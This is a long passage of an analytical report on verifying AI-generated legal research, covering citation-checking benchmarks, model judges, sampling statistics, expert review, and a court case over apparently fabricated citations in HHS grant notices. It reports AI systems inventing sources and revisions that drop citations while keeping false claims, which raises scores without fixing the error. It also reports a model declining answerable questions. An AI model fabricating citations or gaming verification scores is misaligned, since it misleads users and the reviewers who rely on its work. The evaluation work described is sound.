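The Qwen research system cited the most sources and had the lowest trust score. GPT-5, which worked without search tools, cited only two or three sources per report and had the second-highest trust score.

Farui, a legal product from Alibaba, had the highest trust score, but its 0.91 is misleading because the score is averaged over reports, and a report with no citations counts as 1. Farui's 360 citations had an average existence score of only 0.66. Since F and A can't exceed 1, the average citation can't have scored higher than that overall. Probably many of Farui's reports cited nothing, while a smaller number contained many bad citations.

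Li and colleagues gave Qwen 3.6 Plus search tools, which it had lacked in the main test. Searching statutes raised evidence support from 0.32 to 0.34 and trust from 0.77 to 0.80. Adding case search raised support to 0.49, but trust fell to 0.74, below the score without tools. The model now cited 146 cases across the 72 reports, up from two with statute search alone, and the checker couldn't find 29 of them. Adding web search reduced support to 0.42 and left trust unchanged.

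The fall in trust from 0.77 to 0.74 could be chance, because the confidence intervals overlap. The safer conclusion is that case search supplied far more authority without making the citations more reliable. The gain in support is also smaller than it looks, because the support score counts authorities before anyone has checked them.

### Revising a report after the checks

If the checker can't find a source, the obvious fix is to delete the citation. To see how much this fixes, Li and colleagues had a model revise the reports written with statute and case search. The model received only the results of the existence test in one version and the results of all three tests in the other.

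| Version | Trust | Evidence support | Statutes and other rules cited | Cases cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.743 | 0.486 | 849 | 146 |
| Revised after the existence test | 0.813 | 0.449 | 751 | 104 |
| Revised after all three tests | 0.888 | 0.422 | 748 | 74 |

Using all three tests roughly doubled the gain in trust. Checking a full set of 72 reports costs about 10 yuan (less than two US dollars) and takes about two hours, so cost is hardly a reason to check only whether the cited sources exist.

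The last row probably overstates the improvement, though. The same checking procedure supplied the feedback and scored the revised reports, so it could easily miss the same error twice. The model also removed about half of the cases. Trust scores cover only citations, so a false claim that loses its citation no longer lowers the score. Westlaw's tool may have done something similar in 2024, when it stated rules from overruled cases without citing them. A reviewer therefore needs to see what happened to the sentence as well as the citation.

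After the revision based on existence alone, the average fidelity and applicability of the remaining case citations fell slightly. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that removing sources that can't be found doesn't improve the rest. They are right, but the fall is probably an artefact of the scoring. A case that the checker can't find seems to get full marks for fidelity and applicability by default. For example, GPT-5's only cited case scored 0 for existence and 1 for both other tests. Deleting such cases lowers the two averages even if nothing else changes.

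### Web addresses that lead nowhere

Many reports cite web pages, which a program can check without a legal database. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked about 23,000 addresses from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Their software requested each page and, if it didn't open, searched the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, for an old copy showing that the page once existed. If the archive had no copy, they counted the address as invented.

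Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the cited web addresses didn't open, and 3% to 13% had apparently never existed. The two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary search. The difference comes entirely from Google's agent, which invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower share than six of the eight models with ordinary search. All ten systems are now at least a generation old.

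Rao and colleagues call their rates lower bounds, but this is doubtful because the archive doesn't cover the whole web. A real page that it never copied counts as invented once the page disappears. Dead links were also common before AI. According to an earlier study that Rao and colleagues cite, over 70% of the addresses in the *Harvard Law Review* and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer led to the original material.

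A second test checked 168,021 web addresses that three newer models gave in answers to questions from 32 fields, and 8.2% didn't open. The published ranking lists only the ten worst fields and the five best. Law is in neither group, so its rate must lie between 6.2% and 8.3%.

Rao and colleagues also built a small program, urlhealth, that a model can run while it writes. The program labels each address as live, dead, probably invented or unknown, and the model can then replace the bad ones and check again. On 435 questions, the share of addresses that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (Another table in the paper lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's addresses as dead or probably invented, perhaps because it includes addresses the model later dropped.) The much smaller GPT-5 nano also ran the check but kept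 proposing addresses the program had already flagged, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers were still bad.

The status of between 10% and 20% of the addresses remained unknown, mostly because websites blocked automated visits, required payment or timed out. When the researchers opened 600 such addresses from an earlier run in a real browser, 89% belonged to working sites.

The program doesn't read the pages it finds. A model can replace a dead link with a link to a live page on the same subject, and the new link passes even if the page doesn't support the sentence that cites it. The outdated copy of the European Commission's AI Act timeline would pass too if it still opens.

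### Legal scores in DRACO

A report can score high for overall quality even if its citations are weak. *DRACO* (2026) is a benchmark from the AI search company Perplexity, with 100 tasks adapted from real requests to its deep research product. Experts wrote a checklist for each task, and a model judges whether the report meets each item. The score is a weighted share of the items met, with deductions for faults such as false claims.

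Six of the seven systems scored highest in law. Law scores ranged from 62.3% for OpenAI's o4-mini research model to 90.2% for Perplexity's system running on Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 with ordinary search tools got 88.6%, so Perplexity's research system added little in law.

These figures don't mean that 90% of the legal citations were sound. On average, only 3.3 of the 33.2 items on a legal checklist concern citations, and those items mostly give credit for citing particular primary documents. A report could meet all of them and still contain other citations that don't support its claims. *DRACO* doesn't give a separate citation score for law, but the best citation score across all fields was 64.6%.

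The scores also depend heavily on which model is the judge. For the same reports, Perplexity's best system scored 70.5% overall with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top four systems stayed in nearly the same order, so the scores are more useful for comparing systems than for estimating how good any one of them is. Perplexity has an interest in a benchmark that its own product wins, but it also sent tasks back for revision when its system scored above 90%, which made the test harder for that system in particular.

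### Finding planted errors in court briefs

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified over 1,000 American court filings with fabricated citations, and the number is growing each year. They also had eight versions of ChatGPT draft documents from the same 92 prompts. The share of citations that were invented or gave the wrong case name fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.2% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.6% with GPT-5.1. The newer models also cited more cases per document.

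To test whether AI can catch such errors, Liu and colleagues assembled 1,300 short excerpts. They took 1,000 from appeal briefs filed before 2022, when lawyers were unlikely to use language models, and planted errors in half of them. The other 300 are statements about what a case decided, written by older models for Dahl and colleagues' study of legal memory. The checkers reviewed 390 of the excerpts and had to list every wrong passage. The agents could search the web and CourtListener, a free database of American court opinions.

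| Checker | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search | 36.9% | 58.2% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 as an agent | 40.8% | 84.4% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as an agent | 16.9% | 66.9% | 27.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% | 68.8% |

The paper's abstract gives only the recall and F1 score for the GPT-5 agent, which makes it look better than it was. Rearranging the F1 formula gives the precision:

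P = (F1 × R) / (2R − F1) = (0.550 × 0.844) / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

This matches the table. About three in five of the agent's flags were false alarms. The recall figures for each type of error imply that the test contained 314 errors and that the agent found 265 of them. It must also have raised about 385 false alarms. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found only about 197 of the errors but raised far fewer false alarms, about 60.

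An ordinary document would produce an even larger share of false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the full set of excerpts contain an error. If only 5% did, and each checker still flagged correct citations at the same rate, about one in ten of GPT-5's flags would be right, and one in three of Claude Code's. These are rough estimates because a checker can flag several passages for one citation.

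Recall also depended on the type of error:

| Error | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| The name and the reference belong to different cases | 100% | 83.8% |
| The page number is wrong | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| The quotation has altered words | 95.2% | 71.7% |
| The case does not support the claim | 83.2% | 66.4% |

Both checkers were good at the existence test. The last row matters most for legal advice, but it may be too favourable. In the full set, 258 of the 416 errors of this type are the older models' wrong answers about what a case decided, and many of these are probably easier to spot than a missing exception in an otherwise accurate sentence.

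The agent could take at most 30 steps per excerpt. It ran out of steps in 30% of excerpts, which caused more than a third of the misses that Liu and colleagues analysed. The typical excerpt had only two citations, whereas the longest brief in their collection had over 1,000. But the agent also found more than ten genuine mistakes by human lawyers, such as "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, a well-known Supreme Court case.

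### Sources that a checker cannot open

Failing to find a source doesn't prove it is fake. The test excerpts contained 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't match. Many were to decisions identified only by a Westlaw or Lexis number. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 87 of the 132 as errors, GPT-5 flagged 33 and Claude Code flagged 14. Missing records are therefore a serious problem for a careless checker, but they explain fewer than a tenth of GPT-5's false alarms.

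The GPT-5 agent sometimes found another way to confirm a citation. When it couldn't find a 2006 decision with a Westlaw number in CourtListener, it searched the web and found a federal court document that cited the decision. Such a document is reasonable evidence for now, but it will become weaker evidence if fabricated citations keep accumulating in court records, where later searches can find them.

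A free database may have the decision but lack information the checker needs. About a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers, because the official ones come from commercial publishers. CourtListener also doesn't show whether a decision is still good law. Statutes are usually easier to get, but many technical standards are not.

Rao and colleagues cite a test on academic papers in which software detected wrong citations almost perfectly when it could read the source. When the source was behind a paywall, accuracy fell to between 66% and 80%.

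Some checkers accept weak evidence, which hides how many citations they couldn't properly verify. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes a model judge that labelled only 2.7% of 6,852 citations as unverifiable. In about a quarter of those cases, the judge's explanation mentioned that a website had refused access. The judge tended to confirm only that a case with the cited name existed, so it isn't reassuring that just twelve of the unverifiable citations were legal citations.

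Poor text extraction causes false alarms too. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) examined 5,514 references in survey papers on AI, of which an automated check had flagged 939, or 17%. The software had misread 78.5% of the flagged references, and another 16.4% had broken links. Only 5.1%, or about 48, had no close match in the databases, which is less than 1% of all the references examined. A checker that reports "not found", "could not open" and "contradicts the source" as separate results would keep reviewers from treating all 939 as fakes.

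### Judges that share the writer's blind spots

Most of these methods use a model to judge fidelity and applicability. If the judge has learned the same mistake as the model that wrote the report, it may approve the error. For example, both may have been trained on many web pages that describe "limited risk" as a legal category in the EU's AI Act. Using a different model as the judge helps only if that model makes different mistakes.

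*Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) found evidence of shared mistakes on a related task. Four models classified conditions in rules by whether a fixed check could settle them or they needed judgement. For example, comparing dates settles whether a firm disclosed a conflict of interest within three business days, but deciding whether the conflict was "material" needs judgement. On text from the AI Act and from FINRA, which regulates American brokers, the models often disagreed, but when all four classified a condition as settled by a fixed check, they were right 97% of the time. On the operating rules of an AI agent, they were right only 83% of the time when unanimous, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

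Rhodes also used another model as a reference judge. Across groups of conditions, agreement with this judge rose from 30% to 77%, but the share that a fixed check could settle didn't rise. Agreement between models was therefore poor evidence that they were right. The study didn't test citations, its four main models are old, and a model supplied most of the correct answers, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

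Voting among judges has the same weakness. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) checked deep research reports on academic subjects in July 2025. For each cited statement, a model fetched the page, found the most relevant passage and compared it with the statement. The source supported 79% of OpenAI's cited statements and 73% of Google's. For statements without citations, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash searched the web and voted three times each. They accepted 96% of OpenAI's uncited statements and 92% of Google's. Six votes from two closely related models are much weaker evidence than six independent opinions, and Google's research agent also ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

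Comparing the judge's labels with a person's helps, but the result depends on who the person is. In LegalCiteTrust, the judge gave the same fidelity label as a legal expert for 88% of the statute citations in a sample, but that expert had led the work on the judge's instructions. A second expert, who was less involved, agreed with the first on only 80% of the same citations. The judge's labels may therefore reflect one lawyer's way of distinguishing minor omissions from serious ones.

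Ordinary software can check details that need no judgement, such as whether an article number exists, whether a quotation matches the source word for word, and whether a law was in force on a given date. To test how well the judge handles the rest, a company can plant errors in its own reports, as Liu and colleagues did with the briefs, and count how many the judge catches. The planted errors should resemble the ones that matter in the company's field. If the judge accepts Annex I as support for exempting a 300-piece puzzle, its approval of the other citations isn't very reliable, and people will have to check more of them by hand.

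## Expert review and deciding how much to check

A memo for the puzzle publisher could pass every citation check and still omit the federal tracking label or exempt a puzzle with exactly 500 pieces. Finding these problems takes a reviewer who knows the law, and such reviewers rarely have time to check everything.

### What the reviewer has to add

Omissions are the hardest errors to find. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, a study of the New York courts' rules on AI, points out that nothing in a document shows what is missing from it, so the reviewer has to redo the research to find it. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran several AI reviewers on them. The best reviewer caught 71 errors, and all the reviewers together caught 93. The seven errors that every reviewer missed were all deletions.

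To check how the memo applies the rules, the reviewer needs to find out from the client how many pieces the puzzle has, whose brand is on the box and what age it is for. A pipeline usually takes these facts from the question, where they may be wrong.

The publisher may also have asked the wrong question by asking only which toy-safety rules apply. From August 2030, the 600-piece puzzle will apparently not be a toy in the EU, so a correct answer for the EU would be "none", but the publisher would still need to know which other product rules apply.

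### How many claims to check

If 2% of a pipeline's claims are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that a report with 100 claims contains at least one error is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87, or 87%

A company can estimate its pipeline's real error rate by checking a random sample of claims. Suppose reviewers check 300 and find no errors. If the true error rate is *q*, the chance of this result is (1 − *q*)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when:

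*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

With no errors among the 300 claims, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 1%. A single error would raise it to about 1.6%. Lijo (2026) notes in *Counting the Bandages* that showing that an error rate is no higher than *q* takes about 3/*q* checks with no errors, or 3,000 for a rate of 0.1%.

If wrong claims always come in groups of ten, a report with 100 claims behaves like ten independent blocks. The chance of at least one error falls to about 18%, from 87% when errors are independent. The average is still two errors per report, so the reports that do have errors contain many more of them.

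The 1% bound holds if reviewers draw each claim separately from a large pool. In practice, they are more likely to open ten reports and check 30 claims in each. If the claims in a report tend to be right or wrong together, with a correlation of ρ, the 300 checks are worth only:

300 / (1 + (30 − 1) × ρ)

If ρ is 0.1, the reviewers' checks are equivalent to about 77 independent checks, and the bound rises to almost 4%. In the extreme case where an error always affects a whole report, they are equivalent to only ten, and the bound is 26%.

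Neither calculation covers omissions, because an omission leaves no claim to sample. A reviewer can partly address this by listing the applicable rules before reading the memo, perhaps from an old compliance file, and counting how many the memo covers. If the memo covers all 20 rules on a list, the same formula still gives an upper bound of 14% on the share of applicable rules it misses. This bound assumes that the list is a fair sample of the rules that apply, but a list from an old file will leave out new ones.

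Williams also objects that a generated document is a particular piece of writing, not a sample, so statistics don't show whether it is right. This is a good reason not to approve a memo just because the last 300 claims were fine. Sampling is more useful for deciding whether a pipeline is good enough for a type of task, and the result no longer applies once the model, the task or the law changes.

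### Weighting the sample by consequence

A random sample gives a wrong article number the same weight as a wrong deadline. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) used a more practical system to audit Los Angeles debt cases that defendants had lost by not responding. They graded each defect by whether it should have blocked the judgment, reduced the amount or only required an amended filing. Of 188 judgments the court had granted, 4% had a defect that should have blocked them, 10% were for too much money and 32% needed an amended filing.

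A company can sort claims in a similar way before checking them. Suppose a pipeline produces 3,000 claims a month, and 200 of them concern deadlines, exemptions, safety limits or the company's legal role. A random sample of 300 would include only about 20 of those 200. Reviewers could instead check all 200 and a random 100 of the other 2,800.

The two groups then need separate error rates. If the reviewers find four errors among the 200 and one among the 100, the estimated total is 4 + (1% × 2,800) = 32 errors in 3,000 claims, or about 1.1%. Dividing the five errors by the 300 checks would give 1.7%, which is too high because riskier claims are overrepresented in the sample.

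### When the experts disagree or are wrong

Trained reviewers often disagree even when given the same instructions. In the Los Angeles audit, pairs of law students agreed on 88% to 100% of their labels, depending on the legal requirement, so Worledge and colleagues added a third reader and took the majority view. In *GDPval* (2025), by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, experts comparing pieces of professional work agreed 71% of the time.

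A majority vote works well when a reviewer has misread a date, but it can hide a real legal dispute. If two lawyers think that fine-tuning counts as a "substantial modification" under the EU's AI Act and one doesn't, the memo should report the disagreement. Reviewers can calculate the upper bound on the error rate twice, counting the disputed claims first as right and then as wrong. If they agree that 294 of 300 claims are right and disagree about the other six, the bound is about 1% in the first case and about 4% in the second.

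The reference answers may also be incomplete, as Afane and colleagues found when they checked the Labor Department attorneys' survey of state laws. Reviewers should therefore recheck the answers where a tool and the reference differ, and a random sample of those where they match.

### Experiments with law students

Most controlled trials of AI in legal work use law students. An early one, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

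Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, then tested two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI, in the trial mentioned earlier. The students completed six assignments with either tool or without AI. LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) gives these results:

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality, four of the six tasks | 10% to 28% | 8% to 15% |
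| Reduction in time, five of the six tasks | 12% to 28% | 14% to 37% |
| Hallucinations in all the work | 11 | 3 |

The quality gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism, although o1-preview also improved the analysis in three tasks. The evidence on whether either tool improved accuracy was mixed, so a compliance team can't assume that a 28% gain in quality means 28% fewer legal errors.

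In a 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 students a sequence of tasks. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to synthesize legal materials did 50% to 70% better than those who didn't, and worked faster. The AI group also did better on the next stage, when nobody had AI. When everyone then used AI to revise a memo, weak memos often improved, but some strong ones got worse.

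According to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*, Schwarcz thinks fatigue and time pressure may have affected the revisions. Chance may also have played a part, because grades are imprecise. Memos with unusually high grades tend to score lower the next time even if their quality hasn't changed, and those with unusually low grades tend to score higher. No group revised without AI, so it's hard to tell how much of the decline AI caused.

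The trial by Worledge and colleagues is closer to compliance review, because its participants, 66 law students, checked documents in debt cases against a fixed list of seven legal requirements. They had 80 minutes of training and then up to ten minutes per case. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4.1, which recommended a verdict on each requirement and showed the supporting quotations in the case file.

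The assistant raised average accuracy from about 88% to 94% and cut the time per requirement by 26%. Across all requirements, students with the assistant found 75 of 89 defects, compared with 67 for those without it. Six of the eight extra defects concerned a single requirement, that the plaintiff not ask for more than the original complaint did. The assistant also reduced false alarms. Students with the assistant found nine of the 11 most serious defects, compared with eight for those without it.

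Even these students were more careful than the court's attorneys, who spend about four minutes on a case. In one random sample of 92 cases, the court had rejected none for failing these requirements, although six had defects that should have blocked the judgment. Unaided human review is therefore a weaker safeguard than the people who write rules requiring it tend to assume.

These results also weaken the sampling bound. If reviewers catch only 75% of errors, as the unaided students did, finding no errors in 300 claims shows that the error rate is below about 1.3%, not 1%. The trial also did not measure how well people notice requirements missing from the list, because the list was fixed in advance.

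The kind of help reviewers get also matters. Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, gave 206 law students legal complaints with AI highlighting, an AI summary, both or neither. Highlighting cut the time students took by 30% with no measured loss of quality. Summaries made no difference, and adding them made the highlighting less effective. This suggests that reviewers need marked passages in the law more than another summary of it.

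### Overreliance

A reviewer may accept a wrong answer from an AI system that they would have rejected on their own. Worledge and colleagues found a few such cases for most requirements, although students using an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes. The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, only one percentage point less than the students who used it, so their review apparently introduced some errors as well as correcting others.

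Evidence from other professions is more worrying. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen to be just beyond the AI model's abilities. Consultants with AI finished faster but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right than those without it. A similar problem may arise when the pipeline answers a question in an unfamiliar field of law, because the answer can look just as good as one in a field it handles well.

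Lijo also tested how trust affects checking, using AI instead of human reviewers. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their real error rate, the AI reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when given the true rate. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. This is a good reason not to give a model judge a vendor's accuracy claim, though it doesn't show what people would do.

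Judges seem less inclined to defer. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on tools that estimate a defendant's risk, found no evidence of overreliance and, at most, a very modest effect on decisions. However, these tools give judges a score to weigh against their own view, rather than the finished argument that a reviewer gets from a pipeline.

Showing reviewers more of an agent's work may not help. In the user studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read a long record of an agent's steps missed small but important errors. A clearer display of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

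### What checking costs

Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told courts they lacked the time to check AI-generated citations. In *The Verification-Value Paradox*, Yuvaraj (2025) argues that checking AI output by hand often takes up most of the time the AI saves. *GenAI, the Verification-Value Paradox* (2025), a practitioner's reply in Slaw, objects that this argument lacks solid empirical evidence.

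The best available figures come from Patwardhan and colleagues, who tested AI on tasks from 44 occupations. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, 90 times faster than the expert, but its work beat the expert's only 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every attempt and redoes the other 61%, the average time is:

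4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

That is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. GPT-5 is now an old model, but even using a model whose work never needed redoing would be only about 3.6 times faster, because the work would still have to be reviewed.

The calculation assumes that people redo GPT-5's losing attempts from scratch. This underestimates the benefit of using GPT-5, since experts most often rated those attempts "acceptable but subpar", and few people would redo acceptable work from scratch. The calculation also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the reviewer misses, which overestimates the benefit. Experts rated about 3% of the losing attempts catastrophic.

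Lijo's "break-even defect cost" is the time saved per task divided by the number of extra undetected errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per memo and adds three undetected errors per 100 memos, the break-even point is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes, or ten hours. The tool is worth using only if an undetected error takes less time than that to put right. A wrong article number takes far less, but a missed deadline for the gas contractor could take far more.

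Lijo also models how long a reviewer should spend on each draft. In one example, a reviewer who is looking for an error takes five minutes on average to find it and ten to fix it, and an undetected error causes a loss of 600 minutes. Checking then saves time overall only if more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error. To show with 95% confidence that a tool's error rate is below this threshold, a company would have to check 352 drafts and find no errors.

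Overestimating the tool's reliability does much more harm than underestimating it. If at least 8.5% of the drafts contain an error, a reviewer who thinks the tool is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes per draft, but undetected errors turn this into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. A reviewer who thinks it is ten times less reliable than it is loses only seven minutes. These results come from a simple model, not from observing people, and the model assumes at most one important error per draft.

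### When the system should refer a question to a person

A pipeline could reduce reviewers' work by identifying the questions it can't answer. Demir (2026) tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case, and the model has to choose from a list what that case decided. In 1,670 items, Demir removed the right answer from the list, so the correct choice was "none of these".

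Six language models picked a wrong answer in 38% to 86% of those items. Most were cheap models run with little or no reasoning, so stronger models might do better. However, *Solving versus Verifying* (2026) cites an earlier finding that training models to reason made them 24% worse on average at declining unanswerable questions.

Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong answer on 30% of the items that had no right answer. But it chose "none of these" on 26% of the items that did have a right answer, compared with less than 8% for every language model.

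Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on the cost of each error. Compared with the best language model, Jev avoided about 130 wrong picks on the items without a right answer, at the price of at least 660 more needless referrals. That is roughly five extra lookups for each wrong citation avoided. For a safety limit or a filing deadline this is probably a good trade, but it might not be for background reading. (The comparison leaves out items where a model chose a wrong answer although the right one was listed.)

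Asking a model how confident it is works less well. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 Indian contract law cases. ChatGPT was wrong with near-maximum confidence in 6.7% of cases, Perplexity in 15% and Meta AI in 31.7%. Meta AI often applied rules that Parliament had already amended, and its confidence averaged 9.1 out of 10.

A second opinion seems more useful. The best language model's wrong citations fell by half when Demir accepted its answers only if a decision model agreed. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025) describes a tax system that refers a case to an expert unless two separately generated solutions match. Its break-even price, including the expected cost of errors, was $15.78 per tax return, over 90% less than the average American spends on filing. However, two solutions from the same model can share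 a mistake. Agreement is also easier to check in tax, because a solution ends in a number that software can compare.

*Solving versus Verifying* uses a separate check for contradictions in the facts of a tax case. The check caught 70% to 83% of the cases that the system should have declined, and reduced accuracy on sound cases by at most 5.1 percentage points.

A system can also refer too many questions to reviewers. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test on statutes, GPT-4o declined about 13% of questions even when it had all the necessary text. A reviewer who receives many unnecessary referrals may start to approve them without much thought. A referral is more useful if it identifies exactly what is missing. For the gas contractor, that could be whether the AI system is a safety component, which the contractor's engineers can probably answer without a lawyer.

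## Errors found in AI-assisted rules, policies and official reports

The public rarely hears about errors that reviewers miss in a company's compliance memo. Errors in government documents are more likely to come to light because journalists, academics and opposing lawyers also read these documents, and some of them check the footnotes. One of the best-documented cases concerns American grants for preventing teenage pregnancy. A federal judge blocked new conditions on those grants in August 2026.

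### The teen pregnancy prevention notices

Congress has funded the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010 and gave it $101 million for 2026. Three quarters of the grant money (Tier 1) must go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proved effective. The rest (Tier 2) pays for developing and testing new ones. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) sets the conditions in funding notices, which bind all recipients.

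On 23 June 2026, HHS published new notices for both tiers. The Tier 1 notice, *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), requires every programme to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how the healthy body works. Girls learn about the menstrual cycle and ovulation, and boys about testosterone and arousal. Programmes must also include "sexual risk avoidance" education, which both sides in the later lawsuit took to mean abstinence-only education. Counselling must affirm marriage and parenthood. Grants last two years instead of five, and applicants without a current grant get bonus points.

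Three days later, HHS cancelled most of the existing grants. Education Week (2026) counted more than 50 of them, with $143 million still to be paid over two years.

According to the Tier 1 notice, body literacy helps prevent teenage pregnancy, and girls who learn it are "much more likely to remain abstinent compared to their body-illiterate peers". The notice's footnotes look like ordinary academic references, most with a journal, volume and page numbers.

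Kate Talmor, one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, looked for the seven articles cited in the two notices. In a sworn declaration, she reported that she could not find five of them as cited. Two of the five appeared to be completely made up. The other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals.

Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) describes the real articles behind two of the citations. The notice cites a study of overlapping sexual relationships "among adolescents" in the *American Journal of Public Health* as evidence that body literacy leads to healthier decisions. The real study has the same four authors and nearly the same title, but it appeared in *Sexually Transmitted Diseases* in 2002 and its title ends with "urban 18-39-year-olds". The altered title made a study of adults seem relevant to teenagers.

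The second is a review of fertility awareness, a family planning method based on tracking the menstrual cycle. The notice cites it for the claim about abstinence. But the footnote describes the review only as highlighting how fertility awareness education increases knowledge and self-efficacy, which is a different claim, so a careful reader could have questioned the citation without looking up the review.

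As cited, all five articles fail the existence test. Three would have passed if HHS had corrected their titles and journals. However, the plaintiffs' memorandum, published by Public Citizen (2026), argues that the real articles don't support the claims. A reviewer who checked only for existence would have turned an obvious error into one much harder to see.

The plaintiffs filed this memorandum on 15 July, 22 days after HHS published the notices. It would have taken very little checking to find the problem sooner. If the two unchallenged articles are real, someone who looked up any two of the seven at random had a 95% chance of hitting at least one bad citation:

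1 − (2/7 × 1/6) ≈ 0.95

### What the judge decided

On 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper found the new policy likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal term for agency action that is unreasonable or not reasonably explained (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, *Memorandum Opinion*, 2026). His conclusions are provisional because the question at this stage was whether the plaintiffs were likely to win.

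His reasons were that HHS told grantees not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word, required abstinence education in every programme without addressing the evidence that abstinence-only teaching is generally ineffective, and sharply changed its policy without acknowledging or explaining it.

The citations take up little of the 61-page opinion. Judge Cooper wrote that the studies appear either not to exist or not to support the claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He made no finding that HHS had used AI, and he didn't say who wrote the footnotes or how. The count of five out of seven comes from Talmor's declaration, which he quoted.

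HHS would probably have lost this round even if its citations had been accurate. The false citations made a weak case look worse, but the judge didn't need them to rule against HHS. In October 2025, another judge of the same court struck down an earlier HHS notice with some of the same requirements, largely because it was vague and unexplained. In the new Tier 1 notice, HHS also concedes a "near absence of body literacy education standards nationwide", which is hard to reconcile with a law that reserves Tier 1 money for proven programmes.

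Cooper's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) bars HHS from carrying out the policy until the court's final ruling. HHS therefore can't award grants under the new notices, though the judge noted that it could reissue them on the old terms. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. The plaintiffs that had lost grants could still hope to compete for new ones. According to Crosscheck, HHS had not appealed by 1 September.

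### What the press added

Some reports made stronger claims than the court did. The headline of Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) describes an order the judge never gave, since his order doesn't mention AI. The article also quotes a Washington Post account that attributes the count of bad citations to Cooper. The headline of a HealthDay story by Vohnoutka (2026), *Community Health Grants Spared For Now*, says the judge found that HHS "used fake sources", but he wrote that some studies "appear" not to exist. Crosscheck says that five footnotes "were not real", although its own breakdown lists two invented articles and three attributed to the wrong journals.

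These statements misrepresent a real source, which is the same kind of error that pipelines make. An agent that retrieved the Techdirt article instead of the opinion could report that a court had ordered HHS to stop using AI and cite a working link for the claim.

AI is still the most likely explanation for the citations. An official might put an article in the wrong journal by mistake, but would be less likely to do so in three of seven citations and also cite two articles that don't seem to exist. Language models that generate citations without looking up sources produce this mixture of real authors, plausible journals and slightly wrong titles. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, and only HHS's drafting records could confirm it.

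Crosscheck also argues that the fabrications appeared exactly where the law required evidence and none existed. This is consistent with how models work, since a model asked to support a claim with no literature behind it has no real source to find. But the notices cited only seven articles, mostly on this subject, so a false citation could hardly have appeared anywhere else. Public Citizen's copy of the memorandum notes that HHS gave no sources for several other new teaching requirements.

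### Other official reports

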